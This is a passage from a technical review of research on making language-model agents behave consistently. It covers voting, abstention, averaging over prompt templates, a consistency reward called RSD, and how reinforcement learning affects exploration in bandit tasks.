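A vote of three raised scores by between 0.1 and 2 points, far less than self-consistency did on mathematics. Mehta argues that an early wrong action, such as searching for the wrong person, commits an agent to a mistaken course, so its errors are systematic. Mehta didn't test this explanation directly, but *SSRL* (2025) also found only marginal gains from voting on search questions and suggests that the same wrong answers recur across samples.

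Voting can still help agents on other tasks. In *Aviary* (2024), it raised accuracy by about 20 points on two sets of multiple-choice science questions. Because each question had a few fixed options, equivalent answers couldn't split the vote. The software also excluded runs that failed or ended with the agent unsure. A failed run scores zero on its own but doesn't affect the vote if other runs finish, so part of the gain may come from replacing failures rather than outvoting wrong answers.

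### What abstaining gains and costs

Three of the models were 87% to 88% accurate when they answered only if three runs agreed, compared with 74% to 82% for a single run. This comparison is misleading because the two figures cover different questions. Abstaining only selects the questions on which the model was already more accurate. It doesn't improve the answers to those questions, because each of the three runs gave the same answer.

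With abstention, GPT-5 answered 49% of all questions correctly, answered 7% wrongly and declined 45%. A single run answered 80% correctly and 20% wrongly. It would have been right on 69% of the declined questions, so abstaining gave up about 31 correct answers per 100 questions to avoid 14 wrong ones. If declining does neither good nor harm, this is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Giving the wrong customer a large refund might do that much harm, but a slightly poor restaurant recommendation would not.

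Difficulty explains much of the link between agreement and accuracy. GPT-5 was 86% accurate on questions where its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 53% accurate where they followed four or more. This 33-point gap shrank to 7 points among questions that the four models usually answered correctly, and for Claude the gap disappeared. After a statistical adjustment for difficulty, consistency still predicted accuracy for Llama, GPT-5 and Gemini, but not for Claude. The adjustment may also remove some of the real relationship, because difficulty was measured partly from each model's own answers.

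Operators can use low agreement as a warning without knowing why agreement predicts accuracy. A score based on agreement ranked a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success 65% to 74% of the time, compared with at most 55% for the models' stated confidence. *GraphACM* (2026) measured how consistently agents acted in ALFWorld, AppWorld and WebShop, and its score ranked successes above failures 81% of the time on average. However, the agents also acted very consistently on some tasks where they never succeeded.

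These *consistently wrong* tasks limit what abstention can achieve. In Mehta's data, between 5.5% and 10% of questions had at most two action sequences and a wrong majority answer. They made up 61% of Claude's errors but 25% of Llama's, so comparing runs could expose a larger share of Llama's errors. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the answers scored as consistently wrong were correct but worded differently from the reference answer, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the reference used an ampersand.

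Gemini gained only 1.2 points from abstaining, perhaps because its runs often reached the same wrong answer by different routes. Its three runs agreed on a wrong answer for about 17% of all questions, nearly twice its 9% rate of consistently wrong tasks. Mehta attributes the small gain to a high rate of consistently wrong tasks, but this explains it less well because GPT-5 had the same rate.

Comparing Gemini's actions instead of its answers might therefore have worked. On the 122 questions where its ten runs followed at most two action sequences, its accuracy was 86.5%. Under the three-run rule, it answered about as many questions, but its accuracy was 13 percentage points lower. However, the action comparison used ten runs instead of three, and Mehta did not test it as a rule for abstaining.

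### Averaging over prompt formulations

Of the four designs, only averaging action probabilities directly targets the effects of wording. If an agent averages over four templates and rewording one lowers the mug's probability by 12 points, the average falls by only 3 points. Sampling noise remains because the agent still draws its action from the averaged probabilities.

How the probabilities are combined matters when templates disagree strongly. *Multiple Weaks Win Single Strong* (2025), which combines separately trained agents for Atari video games, includes methods that add the agents' probabilities and others that multiply them. Suppose there are two actions, and one template gives the mug a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.01. The average is about 0.46, but multiplying and normalising gives about 0.08. Multiplication can therefore let one template nearly rule out an action,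 which is useful if the action is dangerous but harmful if that template makes the model less accurate.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind of averaging with language-model agents in interactive text environments. In the closest comparison, Wang and colleagues combined answers from different prompts by voting. Their results for LaMDA-137B on three mathematics tests are below.

| Method | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP |
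|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, greedy decoding | 17.1% | 51.8% | 38.9% |
| Three sets of examples, greedy decoding | 18.6% | 57.1% | 42.1% |
| 40 orders of the same examples, greedy decoding | 19.2% | 60.9% | 42.7% |
| One prompt, 40 samples | 27.7% | 75.7% | 53.3% |

Voting over 40 samples from one prompt was much more accurate than voting over 40 orderings of its examples, so varied reasoning improved accuracy more than varied prompts did. The comparison doesn't show which method was less sensitive to wording, because nobody reworded the questions and measured the change.

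Pooling votes from several policies is not clearly better than taking several votes from one. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) compared the two on geometry questions. With nine votes, the difference was between −1.3 and +3.5 points, so it could be zero.

Averaging over templates may be unnecessary, because the designer can always use the template that the agent was trained with. Averaging in unfamiliar templates may also make the agent worse, as adding paraphrases to the training instruction did for Li and colleagues' robot. Averaging makes more sense for users' requests, which the designer doesn't control, but the software would have to paraphrase each request itself, and some paraphrases would change the task.

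Aissi and colleagues' agents would suit a direct test of averaging because they already score every permitted action. A researcher could average the scores over several paraphrases of the goal, reword the original goal, and measure how much the action probabilities and the success rate change. As a control, the researcher could average the same number of decisions sampled from one wording.

### Costs and side effects

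Voting multiplies the cost of running an agent. In Lee and colleagues' test, generating ten proposals per step used nearly ten times as many tokens as generating one. Mehta estimates that three runs of one HotpotQA question cost between $0.03 and $0.15. The extra calls can run in parallel, so voting need not increase the delay as much as the cost.

Side effects are a harder problem. Three complete runs of a refund agent could pay the customer three times before the software compared their answers. If the runs share a database, an earlier run can also change what later ones read, so the runs are no longer independent. Mehta avoided both problems by using tools that only read from a fixed set of documents.

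An operator can run the agents in separate copies of the environment, but copies are not always available. Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on a user's own computer has only that computer to act on. Voting on proposed actions avoids the need for copies because the software carries out only the winning action.

The operator could also reserve the extra calls for actions that can't be undone. Before paying a refund, for example, the software could sample the decision four more times and pass the case to a person unless all five decisions match. This would catch mistakes the model makes only occasionally. If a case misleads the model every time, all five decisions match and the refund goes through unless a check outside the model stops it.

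## Trials of training for consistent behaviour

Voting and abstaining need extra model calls at every decision and leave the policy unchanged. Training can change it, as Aissi and colleagues' contrastive loss did for prompt templates. The methods in this section reward an agent for behaving the same way each time. This can conflict with learning, because an agent has to try different actions to find out which are best.

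### Predicting how far two runs will diverge

Abichandani and colleagues built their step-by-step disagreement score into a measure called *Recursive Semantic Divergence* (RSD), which an agent can receive as a reward. Two independent runs start from the same history h. At each step, GPT-4.1 acts as a *language-inference model* and gives the pair of actions its score d, which is 0 if each implies the other, 1 for a contradiction and 0.5 otherwise. The expected disagreement from a pair of histories onward is

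$$U(h,h') = \mathbb{E}\big[d(a,a')\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(h_{\text{next}},h'_{\text{next}})\big]$$

The RSD of a history is U(h, h), its value when both runs start there.

Suppose an airline's agent looks up the booking with probability 0.9 and otherwise denies the refund at once. Two runs start differently with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Suppose also that runs that start differently disagree for two more steps, and that all other runs agree throughout. With γ = 0.8, the expected disagreement from the second step onward is 0.18 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.324, so the RSD is 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.324, or about 0.44.

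Nobody can compute this for every possible history, so a small network learns to predict it. A fixed model turns each history into a vector, and the network is trained until its prediction for a pair of histories matches the disagreement over the next three steps plus its own discounted prediction for later steps. The trained network can then score a history in one pass, without further runs.

RSD compares actions only at the same step. In Abichandani and colleagues' example, one run books a hotel and then a flight, and the other books the flight first. Both end with the same confirmation, but the first two steps count as contradictions, for a total of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 out of a possible 2.44 for three steps. RSD also counts justified differences as contradictions. If a simulated customer asks for Monday in one run and Tuesday in the other, the two correct bookings count as a contradiction.

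### What the two theorems guarantee

Under one theorem, the probability that the total disagreement between two runs reaches δ is at most U/δ. In the refund example, U is 0.44, so the probability of a total of 2 or more is at most 22%. The true probability is 18%.

Under the other theorem, if the RSD is below 0.25, one group of equivalent next actions has a probability of at least 1 − 2U. With an RSD of 0.1, the agent chooses its next action from that group at least 80% of the time. The proof uses the fact that two actions from different groups score at least 0.5. In the refund example, the agent looks up the booking 90% of the time, but the theorem does not apply because later disagreements also count towards the RSD and make it too high.

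Both guarantees hold for the true RSD, but the network only estimates it. Abichandani and colleagues show that the worst combined error per step from the inference model and the compressed history can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 here. When they checked the inference model on 1,602 pairs of identical tool calls, it labelled 2.3% as contradictions. The worst error per step is therefore 1, and the bound becomes 5, which is also the highest value that RSD can take. The bound is then uninformative, though the average error is probably much smaller.

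The inference model is otherwise accurate but strict. It labelled as contradictions 94% of pairs of calls to the same tool with different arguments, and all 695 pairs of calls to different tools. A program that checked whether two calls were identical would have given nearly the same scores. Other large language models agreed with GPT-4.1 on at least 95% of pairs, but DeBERTa, a smaller model trained for ordinary language inference, agreed on only 42%.

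### RSD as a training reward

Abichandani and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen models to reach histories with a low predicted RSD. They compared this reward with two others. One favours confidence in each token (low *token entropy*), and the other favours a single meaning across several sampled responses (low *semantic entropy*). They trained a fourth group of models to imitate expert demonstrations. The test tasks came from τ²-bench, where the agent serves airline customers, and ToolSandbox, which includes calendar management and web search.

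The main score is higher the more of a task the agent completes and the earlier it does so. Its *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation over eight runs divided by the mean. The table gives this coefficient for each training method, followed by the average share of the task completed.

| Benchmark and model | Untrained | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Demonstrations | RSD | Progress, untrained | Progress, RSD |
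|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.293 | 0.362 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.240 | 0.332 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.309 | 0.349 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.74 | – | – | – | 0.66 | 0.412 | 0.451 |
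| ToolSandbox, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.76 | – | – | – | 0.74 | 0.503 | 0.515 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.44 | – | – | – | 0.36 | 0.705 | 0.768 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.48 | – | – | – | 0.43 | 0.686 | 0.720 |

RSD training lowered the coefficient in seven of the eight settings, by up to 50.5% on ToolSandbox and 30.9% on τ²-bench, and progress rose in all eight. The rise in progress is surprising because the reward doesn't measure it. The prediction network learned from the runs of what Abichandani and colleagues call a strong base agent. When a history leads such an agent to continue predictably, the task may often be going well, so the reward may have favoured competence indirectly.

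The coefficient overstates the gain in consistency, because it also falls when the mean rises. Multiplying it by the mean score gives a rough standard deviation. By this estimate, the standard deviation fell by about 39% for the smallest model on ToolSandbox but only 6% for the same model on τ²-bench, where most of the improvement came from a higher mean. It hardly changed for the two Qwen-3.5 models on ToolSandbox.

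The results are also less favourable when only complete successes count. After RSD training, the 7-billion-parameter model made slightly more progress on ToolSandbox, but the share of runs that finished the task fell from 29.7% to 25.0%. Its pass^3, measured on a selected subset of the tasks, stayed at 28.6%. On τ²-bench, imitating demonstrations raised this model's success rate from 11.2% to 25.0%, while RSD raised it only to 12.5%. With only eight test tasks and eight runs of each, a single run changes the success rate by 1.6 points, so small differences here mean little.

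RSD measured directly in the trained agents was equally mixed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.67 to 0.32 on ToolSandbox but stayed at about 0.87 on τ²-bench. The token-entropy reward also made this model's actions more consistent on ToolSandbox, with an RSD of 0.40, but its results there varied more than before training, so evidently agents can act more consistently without getting more consistent results.

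### Rewarding the same mistake

An agent that always denies the refund has an RSD of zero, the best possible score. Abichandani and colleagues saw no such collapse, which they attribute to training the network on competent runs. They report one τ²-bench task on which training seems to have reinforced failure. Average progress on it fell from 0.375 to 0.125, which is consistent with a drop from three successes in eight runs to one and could easily be chance. However, their comparison of coefficients excludes any task on which one of the models made no progress, so it can't detect a model that has learned to fail every time.

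Rewarding consistency can reinforce a wrong decision. Suppose an agent wrongly denies a refund with probability 0.6 and correctly approves it with probability 0.4, and each run earns a reward equal to the probability that another run makes the same choice. Denying then earns 0.6 and approving earns 0.4, so training makes denial more common, which raises its reward further. A bonus for the correct decision reverses this only if it is greater than 0.2. Once the probability of denial has reached 0.9, the bonus has to exceed 0.8. With a bonus above 1, approving earns more however common denial has become.

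When Abichandani and colleagues added a reward for progress, both consistency and average progress got worse. They suspect the reward was too sparse, since agents sometimes made most of their progress in the last few turns. The result is only weak evidence against rewarding correctness, because they rewarded progress at each step rather than a correct final decision.

### Rewarding agreement across paraphrases

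RSD compares runs that start from the same text, so it doesn't directly reward an agent for acting consistently when that text is reworded. Other methods do, but they train models to answer questions rather than act over many steps. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) samples several answers to each paraphrase of a question and rewards answers that resemble those given to the other paraphrases. Where the right answer is known, the reward also includes accuracy. The researchers measure resemblance by overlap in short sequences of words, which takes little compute but can miss differences in meaning, as with "Your refund has been approved" and "Your refund has been denied", which share four of their five words.

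*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) penalises a model when its answers to equivalent prompts contain different amounts of information. It also rewards informative answers and penalises drifting far from the original model, to keep the model from giving every prompt the same vague answer. But answers with equal amounts of information can still contradict each other. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026), on spatial reasoning, instead checks the answers to a question and an altered version of it as a pair, then uses the result to set a reward for each answer.

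All these methods need to distinguish a stable answer from an unresponsive one. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe *template collapse*, in which an agent's reasoning varies between runs of the same task but is much the same for different tasks. They detect it by measuring how easily the reasoning can be matched to the prompt that produced it. Across their experiments, one such measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while measures of variety had slightly negative correlations. An agent that ignores its prompt is perfectly robust to paraphrase, so a consistency reward, like a robot test, needs a control instruction that should change the behaviour.

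### Agents that settle too early

Language models often explore too little even without a reward for consistency. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) studied this with *multi-armed bandits*. The agent has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from a row of buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own unknown average. *Regret* is the expected reward the agent loses by not pressing the best button every time.

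With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model tried 40% of them, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried only 45%. The models did most of their exploring in the first ten steps, and doubling the run to 100 steps didn't help. Qwen-2.5 models explored even less, trying at most 35% of 20 buttons.

Schmied and colleagues use the term *greediness* for the models' tendency to keep pressing the best button they had found so far. Greedy decoding, which the researchers used for evaluation, may have contributed to this. But sampling would probably not have solved the problem, since in one example the models gave very high probabilities to buttons that had already given a reward.

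The smallest model also tended to repeat actions from its own history. When the researchers repeated one action many times in the prompt, this model chose that action 96% of the time, even if another had earned a higher reward. The largest model did so 14% of the time. Such copying makes an agent's behaviour more uniform within a run, but it can also keep the agent repeating whatever it happened to do first.

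A model could know a good strategy without following it. Schmied and colleagues told the 27-billion-parameter model to use *UCB*, an algorithm that adds a bonus to each button's average reward. The bonus is larger for buttons the agent has rarely pressed and infinite for those it has never pressed. The model identified the right button in its calculations 87% of the time, by the paper's count. Yet in 64% of those cases, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

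Schmied and colleagues call this the *knowing-doing gap*. In their printed example, the model assigns the untried buttons infinite values but then ranks green highest, at about 1.47. This is arguably a mistake in the last step of reasoning rather than a failure to act on a correct conclusion.

### Training agents to explore

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning, using rewards from the buttons and a penalty for invalid actions. After 30,000 updates, the share of the ten buttons that the smaller model tried had risen by 12 percentage points, and its regret had fallen. At 10,000 updates that share had fallen, so a shorter experiment would have led to the opposite conclusion. In at least one comparison, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model had less regret than the trained one, perhaps because 50 steps were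 too few for the extra exploration to reduce regret.

Two of the seven exploration aids tested stood out. Adding 1 to the reward each time a model pressed an untried button during training raised coverage from about 50% to 70%. Making the models try every button once before choosing freely greatly reduced regret at all model sizes, so they could evidently pick a good button once they had seen what each one did. Making 10% of actions random helped only slightly.

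The success of trying everything once also shows that exploration doesn't have to be random. If the agent always presses the buttons in the same order, its choices match across runs during that phase and can diverge only afterwards, when different rewards lead to different choices. Run-to-run consistency concerns whether separate runs match, so it doesn't rule out the variety that exploration requires within a run or across training.

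The training also helped at noughts and crosses, where the smallest model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without a list of legal moves in the prompt, it reached only 0.45. All these models are small or medium-sized and now old, so current models may explore better. The button tasks are also far simpler than most agents' work.

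### Does ordinary reinforcement learning narrow the choice of actions?

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that training made bandit agents greedier. They trained Qwen-2.5 models on five-armed bandits, using either the bandit's rewards or a reward for matching UCB's choice. The table covers 64 runs of 300 steps for each policy, and the language-model policies use the 7-billion-parameter model. An agent counts as having abandoned the best arm if it never chooses that arm again after step 150.

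| Policy | Average reward | Took best-looking arm, first 50 steps | Abandoned the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 48.7% | 0% |
| Trained on the rewards | 1.01 | 78.3% | 4.7% |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 85.4% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 83.3% | 4.7% |
| Always the best-looking arm | 1.01 | 90.0% | 25.0% |

The model trained to match UCB earned slightly more than UCB itself, but it abandoned the best arm in six runs, compared with three for UCB. That difference could be chance, but the model's reasoning suggests a cause. In UCB, the bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing with the total number of steps, so the agent eventually tries it again. The model had learned a version in which the bonus depends only on how often it has tried that arm, so a few unlucky results can make it abandon the arm permanently.

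Greedier choices also made the outcomes of separate runs less alike. Before training, the model chose the best arm on a middling share of steps in most runs. After training, it chose the best arm nearly always in some runs and hardly ever in others. An agent can therefore be very predictable within a run while its early luck determines the result.

These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Schmied and colleagues, whose models at first tried too few actions and learned through training to try more. Chen and colleagues' model at first chose the best-looking arm less than half the time, and training made it choose that arm more often. Reinforcement learning may simply move a policy towards whatever amount of exploration earns the most reward within the length of the training runs.

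Evidence from mathematics and code is also disputed. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises studies in which reinforcement learning raised a model's pass@1 but left its pass@k at large k lower than before training. This suggests that training favours solutions the model already finds easily and loses some rarer ones. *BODHI* (2026) reports an opposing view that the lower scores are due to overtraining and do not show less diverse reasoning.

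A drop in entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a policy's choices are, doesn't show whether the policy has lost useful alternatives. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that entropy also falls when a model stops making errors or stops phrasing one solution in several ways. Grouping successful runs by strategy would better distinguish these harmless changes from the loss of a useful alternative.

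### When variation is worth having

GRPO needs runs of the same task to earn different rewards. Wang and colleagues found that on tasks with little variation in reward, the updates came mostly from the penalties that keep a policy close to its starting point and its choices varied. These penalties do not depend on the task. Training on the tasks with the most varied rewards made the agents' reasoning more responsive to their input and improved performance.

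Some researchers therefore reward variety directly. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), an agent trained without a diversity reward soon used fewer different tools and stopped improving early, while an agent trained with one reached higher final performance. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer specify what should vary, such as the locations an agent visits. Each run earns a bonus for its average distance from the other runs in its group. The bonus has to differ between runs because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which would cancel any bonus that all runs received equally.

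In one ALFWorld task, the ordinary trained agent took the same route in seven of eight runs, while the agent with the bonus used three routes and also succeeded every time. The table shows success on tasks with more than one solution.

| Training | Standard tasks | User rules out some locations | Some locations unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| With diversity bonus | 97.5% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

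The bonus lowered performance by 1.7 points when nothing went wrong and raised it by about 8 points when something did. Part of the gain may be luck, since an agent that picks among three routes will sometimes avoid a blocked one without noticing the obstacle. Still, a policy that has practised only one route has fewer alternatives when that route is blocked.

In deployment, consistency matters more for decisions than for the steps that lead to them. Two customers with identical claims should get the same refund, but it rarely matters whether the agent checks the booking or the payment first. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let operators exclude agreement between action sequences from the reliability score where flexibility is useful. RSD, however, penalises a different order of steps as heavily as a contradictory decision.

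A designer could instead encourage exploration early in training and later reward correct decisions that stay the same across runs and paraphrases. Turning off sampling at the end is riskier, as DeepSWE's losses under greedy decoding showed. A fair trial would give this schedule and RSD the same amount of training, then compare pass^k on new tasks, with reworded requests and with some of the usual tools unavailable.
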